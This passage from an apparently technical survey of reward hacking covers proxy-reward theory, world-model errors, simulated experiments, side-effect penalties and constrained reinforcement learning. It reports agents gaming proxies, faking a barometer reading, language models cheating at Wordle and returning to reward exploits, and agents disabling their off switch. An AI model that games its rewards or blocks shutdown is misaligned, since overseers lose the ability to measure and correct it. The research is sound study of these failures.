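If designers know that the angle between the proxy and the true objective is at most θ, they can stop before any objective within that angle starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the right moment is when the next stretch of training satisfies

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < |R| sin θ

where |R| is the steepest possible gain per unit of distance. In the square, |R| is √5, or about 2.24. With θ = 53° the threshold is 1.79. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance, so training continues. The stretch along the side gains only 1, so training stops at the turn, where the true objective is at its highest point on the path. Designers who wrongly believed that the angle was at most 20° would use a threshold of 0.76 and train to the end.

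The rule is pessimistic because it protects against the worst objective within the angle. If fast lobby trips were harmless, stopping at the turn would lose a quarter of a point without preventing any harm. In the experiments, early stopping prevented every fall in true return, but it also lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also doesn't find the best policy, which is the corner of the square for "fast in the corridor, slow in the lobby". The true objective is 2 there, but the path never goes near that corner.

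The hardest part is finding θ, the angle between the proxy and the true objective. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from expert judgements or from the data used to learn the reward. But the angle depends on all possible behaviour, including things the robot has never done, so a proxy could match the experts on thousands of ordinary trips and still be at a wide angle to the true objective.

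### Proxies that cannot be hacked

Stopping early would be unnecessary if increasing the proxy reward could never reduce the true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each room equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is not hackable, provided each plan either includes a room or leaves it out. Any plan with a higher proxy reward then includes more of the two rewarded rooms, so the owner values it at least as much even if it leaves out the kitchen.

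This stops working if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic, and only half the time, gives a proxy return and a true return of 0.5 each. Always cleaning only the kitchen gives a proxy return of 0 and a true return of 1. The proxy now ranks the worse policy higher, because the robot can gain a little proxy reward without cleaning a whole extra room.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds for any set of policies that has volume, meaning that it includes every small variation on some policy. If two rewards are not hackable on such a set, they must rank all its policies identically, unless one of them gives them all the same value. At any interior point of the square, the proxy and the true objective rise in different directions, so some small step raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score nearly the best on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly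 deterministic, does not avoid this result, because these sets still have volume.

In a finite set of policies, one cannot move from one policy to another in arbitrarily small steps. Suppose the true reward changes gradually into its opposite. Any two policies must tie before they swap places in the ranking. The reward at the first such tie is a safe proxy, because it gives equal value to at least two policies that the true reward ranks differently but does not reverse the order of any pair.

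The original theorem stated that such a proxy exists for any finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visits. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the visits must not all lie on one line. For example, with only two policies, a second reward can only rank them the same way, reverse them or treat them as equal, so no useful proxy can differ from the true reward. The correction is minor, since the visits of larger sets of policies rarely all lie on one line.

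Neural network policies can usually vary continuously, so the theorem for sets with volume is more relevant. The theorem does not mean that training will go wrong, because many of the pairs that make a proxy hackable include a policy with a high true return that training on the proxy would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to learn a policy that solves climate change. Their definition also treats a proxy that omits scratched paintwork the same as one that omits deaths. They recommend using learned rewards to produce a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy before deploying it.

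### Errors in a learned model of the world

An agent with a perfect reward can still learn the wrong behaviour if it trains in a world model, a learned estimate of the transition probabilities T. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if one policy is better than another in the model but worse in the real environment. The paper proves that, on any set of policies with volume, every world model is exploitable unless the policies have exactly the same ranking in the model as in the real environment, or are all equally good in one of the two.

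The earlier proof does not apply here, because return is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof compares how the two returns respond to small changes in the policy. Unless both returns always rise in the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The same argument proves the theorem about rewards.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* finds no matching guarantee that a safe but imperfect model exists for finite sets of policies. Its counterexample has three policies, one that earns a reward at every step, one that never does and one that falls in between. Every model ranks these three correctly, so this case is harmless, but nobody has found a general condition that makes other finite sets safe.

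The paper offers a weaker guarantee, which allows small disagreements. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for any state and action the model puts at most a share δ of the probability in the wrong place. Then the model and reality never rank two policies in opposite orders by more than ε each, as long as the planning horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

H = ½ [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

With ε = 1 and δ = 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Extending it to 101 steps requires a model with a hundredth of the error.

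Heavy penalties for accidents make this guarantee much weaker, because ε is measured relative to the whole range of rewards. Suppose a car earns 100 for a trip and loses 10 million for a crash, which is roughly the penalty needed to tolerate one crash per million kilometres. If the designers accept a disagreement worth one trip, ε is about 0.00001. With δ still at 1%, the safe horizon shrinks to 1.001 steps, barely beyond the present one. This is a worst case, and many models with errors of that size will do better.

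### Proxies that agree with the true objective on ordinary behaviour

Designers usually choose a proxy by picturing how an agent or a person typically behaves. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formalises this with a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. It defines a reward as a correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is above zero over the states and actions the base policy visits. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

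*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that this definition is less strict than the one by Skalse and colleagues. In the square, with the untrained robot as the base policy, r is 0.62. The true objective starts at 0.5 and later falls from 1.25 to 1. Because it ends above its starting value, Laidlaw and colleagues would not call this reward hacking. The two rewards are still hackable under Skalse and colleagues' stricter definition.

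Their main theorem sets a minimum for how much the true return improves:

true gain / σ ≥ (1/r) [proxy gain / σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

Here σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the true and proxy rewards under the base policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how much the new policy's visits differ from the base policy's. It grows quickly when the new policy often does things that the base policy rarely does. The theorem applies only if the base policy has some chance of doing anything the new policy might do.

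For the hospital robot, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.47 points per round where the path turns and 0.43 at the end. The actual gains are 0.75 and 0.5. A designer who maximised the guarantee would prefer the turn to the end, without measuring bruises during training. But the designer would need to know r, which can't be estimated without some record of bruises under the base policy.

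In practice, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty for χ² from the proxy during training. They compare visits instead of actions because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step takes similar actions, but leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues also tested the pandemic simulation whose proxy omits political cost. Plain training on the proxy lowered the true return from −12.3 to −29.6. The best version of the χ² penalty raised it to −10.7, while training directly on the true reward raised it to −2.7. Staying close to the base policy therefore prevented the drop in return but achieved only about a sixth of the improvement from training on the true reward. The test also somewhat overstates the method's performance, because they used the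 true reward to choose the strength of the penalty.

### Training against every plausible objective

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further by training against every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the base policy. For each candidate policy, they work out which of these rewards would make it look worst, and then improve the policy's return on that reward. After rescaling the rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, the agent maximises

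r · p − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − p²)

where p is the average proxy reward under the new policy. The main change from the earlier method is the p² inside the square root. Some departure from the base policy is unavoidable if the proxy is to rise at all, and the new formula does not penalise that part.

This raises the hospital robot's guaranteed gain from 0.47 to 0.62 at the turn and from 0.43 to 0.5 at the end. At the end, the guarantee equals the actual gain because the hospital's true objective happens to be the worst possible one for that policy.

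In five test environments, the new method had better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues, and its true returns remained competitive. The method still requires a choice of r, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to make it. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for diabetes treatment.

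Liu and colleagues also tested a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as infections and the severity of restrictions. It performed better when the assumption held, and designers can use its worst-case weights to see which features a policy neglects. But it lost much of its advantage when the test included features missing from training, as an unrecorded risk would be.

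Behaviour that the base policy never shows is a problem for both methods. The correlation places no limit on how bad such behaviour could be, so in theory the agent should avoid it completely. In practice, a neural network estimates how unusual each action is, and it can miss rare events. Liu and colleagues found that some trained policies still did things the base policy never did, and excluded those runs when calculating returns.

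Rare harms also distort the estimate of r. If one trip in 100,000 kills someone, a record of 10,000 trips has about a 90% chance of containing no deaths. The correlation estimated from a record with no deaths would be the same as if the danger did not exist.

### Does losing information cause reward hacking?

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* offers a broader explanation, the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People's aims depend on many features of a situation, and an evaluator compresses these features into a score. Different behaviours then receive the same score, as when a valid proof and a fabricated one both end in the right answer. Optimisation pushes the agent towards these blind spots wherever a high score is easier to get than real success. When designers repeatedly update the evaluator and the agent together, the two can adapt to each other in ways that preserve the blind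 spots.

The hospital robot's contact flag fits this description because it gives a child and a carton the same score. The hypothesis is a way of organising examples, not a theorem. The survey overstates the case when it calls reward hacking an inevitable consequence of optimising with limited information.

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, objects that compression alone does not prove that hacking will follow, because a single number can preserve the full ranking a task needs. A score can also be wrong everywhere and still be harmless. If the proxy is always the true reward plus 5, for example, the ranking of policies does not change. The risk of hacking depends on whether optimisation favours the behaviour that the proxy overrates.

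Wahi illustrates this with a system that can produce five outputs:

| Output | Usual probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without optimisation, the average true reward is 0.31. One way to optimise is to draw several outputs and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Under proxy A, drawing more outputs first raises the average true reward to about 0.68, because c replaces a and b. With many more draws, the rare output e is kept most often and the average falls towards 0.10. Under proxy B, the average falls from the start, because the overrated output a is already the most common.

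Under the usual probabilities, proxy A has a correlation of 0.93 with the true reward, and proxy B has a correlation of −0.43. Someone who checked the proxies on ordinary behaviour would therefore reject B and approve A. Such checks work well for harms that already happen often, but poorly for harms that become common only under optimisation.

Wahi also shows that staying close to the original behaviour does not by itself stop the proxy from overrating a policy. In another small example, one policy moves about twenty times as far from the starting point as another, by a standard measure of distance. The proxy still overrates the nearer policy more, because that policy moved towards the proxy's error while the other moved away from it.

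### When an unrecorded risk gets worse

Designers can apply the same reasoning to a single risk factor. If h(s, a) is the chance that taking action a in state s causes the harm, the expected amount of harm is

H = Σ h(s, a) η(s, a), summed over all states and actions

Training makes the harm more frequent whenever it shifts visits, on balance, towards actions with a higher h.

Suppose the hospital robot bruises someone on one in 50 fast trips through the lobby and one in 500 slow ones. Over a thousand rounds, the untrained robot bruises 11 people. The number rises to between 15 and 16 where the path turns and to 20 at its end. Bruises increase from the start of training, but the true objective still improves at first because the time saved in the corridor outweighs them. Early stopping protects the hospital's overall objective, but the robot still bruises about 40% more people than before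 training.

An unrecorded risk also gets worse when the precaution against it reduces the reward. If the robot pauses for a second at each blind corner, and nothing in the reward reflects near misses, training will remove the pauses. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell on proxies that include only some of the features people care about. Optimising such a proxy can make the true reward arbitrarily low if each further gain in a feature is worth less to people and requires giving up more of something else.

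A risk may instead decline at first. If bumping into a visitor usually delays the robot by ten seconds, a reward for speed will discourage bumping even though nobody records the collisions. This protection lasts until the robot learns to brush past people without stopping.

The risk stays unrelated to the reward if the safe action and the harmful action have the same reward and lead to equally good prospects. Suppose the hospital gives no points for speed in the lobby, so the proxy is 2x. The path then runs straight to the side of the square and ends there. Half the lobby trips are still fast, and there are 11 bruises per thousand rounds. Exact ties are probably rare, because most precautions take time or energy. They also offer no protection, since the reward would not stop the robot from drifting towards more fast trips for some other reason.

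These calculations assume that h stays fixed, which may be false when the state leaves out something that affects h. For example, a robot that finishes its earlier deliveries sooner may start reaching the lobby during visiting hours, when each fast trip is more dangerous. If its state does not include the time of day, these visits will look the same as before, and the hospital will discover the change only from the number of bruises.

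## Experiments in simulated environments

Most of the theorems assume exact algorithms and small, fully known problems, but real agents learn by trial and error, usually with neural networks. Experiments in simulated environments test how such agents behave. The experimenters write the true objective themselves, so they can measure how well an agent does on it even if the agent trains on something else.

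### A correct reward and a misleading barometer

Ashton tested an agent whose reward was exactly what its designer wanted. The agent is a dog in Scotland that decides whether to wear its coat for a walk. At each step the air pressure is high or low with equal probability. High pressure brings sunshine at the next step 90% of the time, and low pressure brings rain 90% of the time. A barometer in the house shows the correct pressure 90% of the time.

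The dog can wait, leave with its coat, leave without it, or press a button that sets the next barometer reading to "high". The button does not affect the pressure or the weather. A walk earns 8 points without a coat in sunshine and 4 points with a coat in rain. The wrong choice loses 8 points in either weather, and waiting or pressing the button loses 1 point.

After a genuine high reading, the chance of sunshine is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so leaving without a coat earns 0.82 × 8 − 0.18 × 8 = 5.12 points on average. After a press, the barometer reads "high" whatever the pressure is, so the chance of sunshine is 50% and leaving without a coat earns 0 on average.

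Ashton hid the pressure and trained two standard algorithms, DQN and A2C, ten times each. DQN learns a value for each action in each state and draws its training examples from a memory of past experience. A2C learns only from experience generated by its current policy. All the strategies below leave without a coat when the barometer reads "high", so they differ only in their response to a low reading. The expected rewards follow from the probabilities above, ignoring discounting.

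| Response to a low reading | Expected reward | DQN runs | A2C runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a high reading | 4.12 | 0 | 10 |
| Leave with the coat | 3.48 | 0 | 0 |
| Press the button, then leave without the coat | 2.06 | 10 | 0 |

The measured averages were 4.15 for A2C and 2.05 for DQN. When the dog could see the pressure, DQN found the best strategy in all ten runs and A2C in only seven, so the difference in averages does not mean that DQN is simply the weaker learner.

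In a second experiment, the pressure had a 75% chance of staying the same from one step to the next. Low pressure therefore tended to last, which made waiting less useful, but the current weather gave a further clue to the pressure. In all ten runs, A2C learned the best strategy, which was to follow the barometer but wait a step if it read "low" while the sun was shining. DQN pressed the button after every low reading in eight runs. In the other two, it pressed unless the barometer and the weather both pointed to high pressure.

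DQN's average reward fell to 0.87, against 3.58 for A2C. Pressing loses more reward here because a low reading usually means low pressure, which will probably persist. The chance of sunshine after a press is only about 34%.

The mistake is possible because the state includes the barometer reading and the weather, but not whether the dog has pressed the button. A genuine high reading and a faked one are therefore the same state, just as a child and a carton are the same contact for the hospital robot. If an algorithm estimates a single value for "high" that is better than its value for "low", pressing looks better than waiting, because pressing always leads to "high" and waiting does so only half the time.

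Ashton suggests that DQN's memory is the cause, since it mixes good walks after genuine readings with bad walks after presses and does not record which event each walk followed. The experiments did not test this hypothesis. Another possible explanation is that DQN evaluates a press using the estimated value of the state that follows. A2C usually uses the rewards received over the next few steps, so a wet walk directly lowers the return credited to the press.

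Ashton classifies the result as the causal variant of Goodhart's law, because the barometer predicts sunshine until the agent interferes with it. But the barometer was never part of the reward, so an audit of the reward would have found nothing wrong. Ashton notes that adding the dog's earlier actions to the state might solve the problem, but this would not work where an action's effects last longer than the recorded history.

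Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied a related failure in the Atari game Pong. Their agent could not see the opponent, but it learned from recordings of an expert that could see the whole screen. The expert tends to aim for the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so centre shots look better in the recordings than they are.

Both ordinary DQN and a version that can remember earlier frames failed. A DQN agent that played the game itself with the restricted view also failed, which suggests that the restricted view was part of the difficulty. Li and colleagues propose an alternative that uses the worst possible outcome for whatever the recordings cannot show. If the expert chose an action in 20% of the cases that look alike to the learner, the algorithm gives the observed results a weight of 20% and uses the worst possible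 outcome for the other 80%. It consistently beat standard DQN across twelve games with hidden information.

### Nine rewards with deliberate mistakes

In 2022, when most evidence of reward hacking was anecdotal, Pan and colleagues wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks and trained agents of different sizes on them. They sorted the flaws into three kinds: wrong weights, where the reward covers the right things in the wrong proportions; a wrong concept, where it measures the goal by the wrong quantities; and too narrow a scope, where it measures the right thing only in some places or at some times.

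| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did larger agents get a lower true reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too lightly | Weights | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too lightly | Weights | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Rewards high average speed, not short journeys | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near a junction | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Gives too little weight to health | Weights | No |
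| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Concept | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Penalises jerky movement too lightly | Weights | No |
| Riverraid | Adds a penalty for shooting | Concept | No |
| Blood glucose | Rewards low health risk, not low cost | Concept | Yes, gradually |

The largest agents had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. For five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as agents got larger. In four of these, it fell suddenly because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. For example, larger traffic controllers began stopping a car on the slip road.

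In the pandemic task, larger agents tightened restrictions earlier, before many infections were visible. This kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. The strategy counted as a failure only because imposing rules without an obvious reason is politically damaging.

Other kinds of capability mattered besides size. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the proxy return stayed about the same and the true return fell. More testing for infections had a similar but smaller effect in the pandemic task. The Riverraid proxy for jerky movement still worked when size increased but failed with longer training, so a "no" in the table does not mean that a proxy is safe.

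Checking the proxies on ordinary behaviour would have caught few of these problems. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 runs, early in training and at the point of highest proxy reward. The correlation was strongly positive at both points in most cases, even where true reward had fallen. Only the proxy for average speed had a negative correlation.

They also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy. They measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, where guessing would score 50%. Each detector scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks. One scored 89% on a traffic task but 45% on the pandemic task, so a detector that works for one flaw may be useless for another.

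### What later experiments changed

In the glucose task, whether larger agents did better or worse depends on which reward the experimenters call true. Pan and colleagues defined the true objective as minimising the cost of treatment. Larger agents gave more insulin and made dangerously low blood sugar less likely, but the total cost rose. At the prices they used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, an agent costs more overall only if it uses over 4,200 extra units for each visit it prevents.

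Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the labels, making patient health the true objective and the cost of insulin part of the proxy. Under these labels, giving extra insulin that protects the patient counts as success, and saving money at the patient's expense counts as reward hacking. People have to choose which reward to treat as the true objective, because the simulator can only measure how far the two diverge.

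Laidlaw and colleagues confirmed that agents trained only on the proxy do badly in these environments. In traffic control, true return fell from −2.28 under a base policy modelled on human driving to −57.4. In glucose control, it fell from −72.6 to −599. Penalising agents for departing from the base policy's pattern of state visits raised these returns to −1.15 and −47.6. The gain over the base policy was about 85% of the gain from training on the true reward, compared with only a sixth in the pandemic task. They compared penalties rather than agents of different sizes, so they did not test whether larger agents do worse.

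The penalty may also be less reliable than it appears from these figures. When Liu and colleagues retrained the method on the pandemic task, its final true return was lower than the base policy's. It was higher only when they estimated more carefully how unusual each visit was.

Another approach, described in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, is to correct the proxy reward using people's preferences between runs of the trained agent and runs of a reference policy. The method mostly lowers the reward for the worse run instead of raising it for the better one, on the assumption that a flawed reward is usually too generous. On Pan and colleagues' tasks, it matched or beat the alternatives and generally needed far fewer comparisons.

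The preferences in these tests came from a simulated judge, which is more reliable than a person who has to notice political costs or a slightly worse treatment. The correction also depends only on the state, the action and the next state, so it can fix a wrong weight but can't account for a risk that the state leaves out.

Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to get worse as agents became more capable. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a later study of small language models, suggests that capability can also reduce hacking. Its models returned to exploiting a flawed reward when they could not earn enough by solving problems properly. When the problems were easier, the stronger of two models kept solving them honestly, while the weaker one went back to hacking. Both models started hacking sooner when the experimenters limited how many correct solutions could count towards each update.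 A more capable agent may therefore find more exploits but have less need to use them, because it can earn enough reward by solving the problems.

Sudden changes in behaviour may also be more predictable than they seemed in 2022. *SimHack* (2026) describes a method for predicting, before training starts, when reward hacking will begin. Its predictions carried over to other model sizes, learning rates and orders of training tasks. The method is better suited to comparing the risk of different training set-ups than to reproducing a training run in detail.

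### Penalties for side effects

A designer who wants a robot to deliver medicine is unlikely to list every object it should not break. Researchers have therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment, so that designers need to specify only the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the reward at each step as

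task reward − β × (deviation from a baseline)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The baseline is the state of the world to compare with, and it plays a similar role to the default action in counterfactual harm.

A simple measure of deviation is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. This gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because neither is reversible. Relative reachability instead measures how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

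d = (1/|S|) Σ max{0, reach(baseline, s) − reach(now, s)}, summed over all states s

Here reach(x, s) is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher if the agent can get from x to s more easily. Suppose the hospital robot pushes a linen trolley, and the ward has 100 possible arrangements. If pushing the trolley along the wall rules out 10 of them and wedging it in a corner rules out 60, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.6. In a grid world with a similar choice, agents with this penalty took the longer, safer route. Agents with the simple measure or no penalty pushed the box into the corner.

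### How each baseline can fail

Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines, each of which can give the agent a reason to do something undesirable.

| Baseline | What the agent's effects are compared with | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | The agent prevents changes that other people make |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | The agent undoes its own useful work |
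| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had done nothing at the last step | The agent ignores damage that doing nothing would also cause |

The first failure appeared in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent only has to reach a goal square. But eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent that compares the world with its starting state takes the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

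In another test, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt before it falls off and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline treats an intact vase as a deviation. The agent therefore collects its reward and puts the vase back on the belt, and it falls off and breaks.

With no penalty, agents did well in both tests, scoring 0.8 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour. With a relative reachability penalty that used the starting state as the baseline, they scored 0 in the sushi test, because the penalty created a problem that the original reward did not have.

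Stepwise inaction avoided both failures. But it can be a poor baseline, as in a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car then adds no damage compared with the baseline, so the agent has no reason to avoid it. A baseline of following the road would work better, but it applies only to driving.

Comparing only the next state would also miss delayed damage, such as the smoke that later comes through the wedged fire door. Krakovna and colleagues handle this by running two simulations, one starting after the action and the other after doing nothing instead. In both, the agent does nothing from then on. Smoke gets through only in the simulation where the agent has wedged the door, so the method penalises that action.

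This requires a good simulator, and Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect one for the baselines. The exact measure also needs the reachability between every pair of states, which is impractical to compute in environments much larger than a grid world. The researchers also chose β by checking which value gave the best behaviour under the true objective, which designers of a real robot could not do so directly.

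### Attainable utility in a larger environment

Attainable utility preservation replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary rewards, which need not have anything to do with the task. The agent pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue them. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write the reward as

R(s, a) − (λ/n) Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|, summed over n auxiliary rewards

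where Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return the agent could get on auxiliary reward i after taking action a. The baseline is doing nothing for one step. The idea is that breaking things tends to affect many possible goals, probably including the ones the designer forgot to mention.

They tested this in SafeLife, a set of game worlds in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells, but destroying green cells along the way does not affect its reward. According to *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which introduced these worlds, side-effect penalties needed more research before anyone could apply them to large, changing environments.

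A single auxiliary reward, learned from random exploration, reduced damage to the green cells by about 25% to 72% across four tasks, compared with the same algorithm without the penalty. Task reward was higher in two tasks, about the same in one and lower in one.

With a cruder penalty for any difference from the starting state, the agent did less damage in two of the tasks where little else changed. But in the task where new cells appeared at random, it usually wandered around without earning any reward. With the attainable-utility penalty, the agent stopped moving when Turner and colleagues increased λ far enough. They trained and tested most agents on the same small sets of worlds, and agents tended to do more damage when there were more worlds.

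The effect of a penalty also depends on whether it applies to all changes or only to losses. Krakovna and colleagues tested agents that could disable their off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for changes in either direction generally did not. Being switched off is a loss of options, so preventing it brings no penalty when only losses are penalised. But penalising every change also discourages an agent from improving anything.

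Researchers still use both versions of the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes penalising changes in both directions, while *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses a stepwise inaction baseline and penalises only negative changes.

Neither relative reachability nor attainable utility would protect the child from the original hospital robot. A bruise leaves no lasting trace in the robot's state, so it does not change which states the robot can reach or what rewards it could earn. Relative reachability also gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning different weights from people, but someone outside the problem would again have to judge how much each kind of damage matters.

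### What a built-in gap can prove

When experimenters build a gap between the reward and the true objective, they can change one thing at a time and measure the result. Pan and colleagues wrote both the true reward and the proxy reward, so they could show that the true reward falls while the proxy rises. Ashton built the gap into the state instead of the reward, and revealing the pressure was enough to eliminate DQN's mistake. DQN learned to press the button in all ten runs. If it learned to do so only half the time, that result would occur about once in a thousand experiments, so the mistake is a reliable result of that algorithm in that environment.

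These experiments do not measure how often designers make such mistakes. Pan and colleagues chose their nine proxies to illustrate three kinds of flaw, so we cannot use the five failures to estimate how often real rewards fail. Even if they had drawn the nine at random from real projects, the result would be consistent with a failure rate anywhere between about 20% and 85%. Later studies add little on this, because they mostly reuse environments and proxies that researchers already know cause trouble.

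Sometimes an agent finds a gap that nobody planned. Pan and colleagues expected their penalty for shooting in Riverraid to lower the game score, but larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more. Some agents instead found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, which earned a high proxy reward without playing. This case is better evidence that gaps arise by accident, but a single case doesn't show how common they are.

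The audit of driving rewards is better evidence of how often reward errors occur, because researchers had written those rewards for their own projects. It found serious weighting errors in all nine rewards it could check, but no blatant cases of trained agents exploiting loopholes. A reward can therefore be badly wrong without producing the striking behaviour that experimenters usually look for.

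When experimenters plant an exploit, they can count exactly how often agents use it. In one test from *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), language models played ten games of Wordle in a row and could look up the hidden solution. Three of the five models did so, often only after several games, and once a model had cheated it almost always cheated again. The rate of cheating depends on how easy the exploit is to find and how long the agent has to look for it, both of which the experimenters choose.

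## Safety constraints in theory and in tests

Side-effect penalties spare designers from listing what an agent must not damage. In most work on safe reinforcement learning, designers instead name the unsafe events, count them with a cost function and limit the count. This can fail because the agent exceeds the limit, or because it stays within the limit but causes harm that the cost function doesn't count. Researchers have studied the first failure far more than the second.

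### Why designers prefer a budget

A designer who uses a penalty must express harm in units of task success, such as seconds of delay per contact. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which presents a set of simulated test tasks, argues that this leaves the designer to balance performance against safety, whereas an explicit constraint lets the agent find the balance within a limit. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) gives the example of a heating system, where it is easier to require comfortable rooms and minimise energy use than to decide how many kilowatt-hours a degree of discomfort is worth.

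A penalty can also leave an agent with a reason to break the constraint slightly. Suppose the hospital robot gains 10 points for each contact above its budget, and the designers subtract ρ times the square of the excess. The robot then scores highest with an excess of 5/ρ. It exceeds the budget by 0.1 contacts per round if ρ is 50 and by 0.001 if ρ is 5,000, but no finite ρ brings the excess to zero. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties like this one typically match the constraint exactly only as the weight ρ goes to infinity, and that large weights can make training noisy and the agent too cautious.

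Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared their constrained method with an ordinary agent trained with a penalty, using a humanoid robot that had to squat without dropping its base below 0.4 metres. The ordinary agent did about as well when the penalty had the right weight, but that weight depended heavily on the task, and they saw no clear way to choose it in advance. When they trained a drone to avoid obstacles, larger penalties made training unstable. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) defines a robot's whole task through constraints, so that nobody has to tune weights by hand.

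A limit on contacts still implies a penalty for each one, λ, but the algorithm finds its value. If λ settles at 30 for the hospital robot, allowing one more contact would save about 30 seconds of delay. The hospital can use that figure to reconsider the limit.

Constraints can also reduce performance only slightly when they limit the right thing. In one episode from *CRAX*, an unconstrained agent cut through hazards and reached 33 goals, while a constrained agent went round most of them and reached 31.

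### What a cost function can leave out

The main objection is that a cost function can omit the same facts as the reward. With a limit of 0.2 contacts per round, the hospital robot may make 200 contacts in a thousand rounds. If one contact in a hundred involves a child, two of those contacts are with children. If the fastest route within the limit runs past a playroom, where one contact in ten involves a child, the robot still makes 200 contacts, but 20 of them are with children.

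Lowering the limit to 0.02 would bring the number back to two. The robot would then have to be as careful with every carton as with a child, because each contact still has a cost of 1.

Many agents learn their own summary of past observations instead of using a state defined by a designer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a variable the agent needs to choose between safe actions. For example, a delivery robot's camera may have recorded a child going behind a curtain. If this never affected delivery times, the learned summary can drop it.

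Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, therefore train such a summary to predict cost as well as reward. The summary then also keeps information that predicts the recorded cost. If that cost is 1 for contact with anything, the summary may include the fact that something is behind the curtain but not that it is a child.

Rules in ordinary language do not avoid the problem. Wachi and colleagues mention constraints in formal logic and in natural language, and consider the natural-language ones promising because the public can understand them. Hospital staff could check "never touch a child" more easily than a formula, but the software would still need a variable that stands for "child".

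### Three kinds of constraint

Designers also have to choose how strictly to limit the cost. Wachi and colleagues compare seven forms of constraint, and three of them illustrate the main differences. An expected cumulative constraint is the usual budget on the average total cost of an episode:

C(π) ≤ b

A probabilistic constraint limits the chance of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode:

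P(sₜ is unsafe for at least one t) ≤ δ

An every-step constraint rules out any single step with a cost above a limit d:

P(c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d) = 1, for every t

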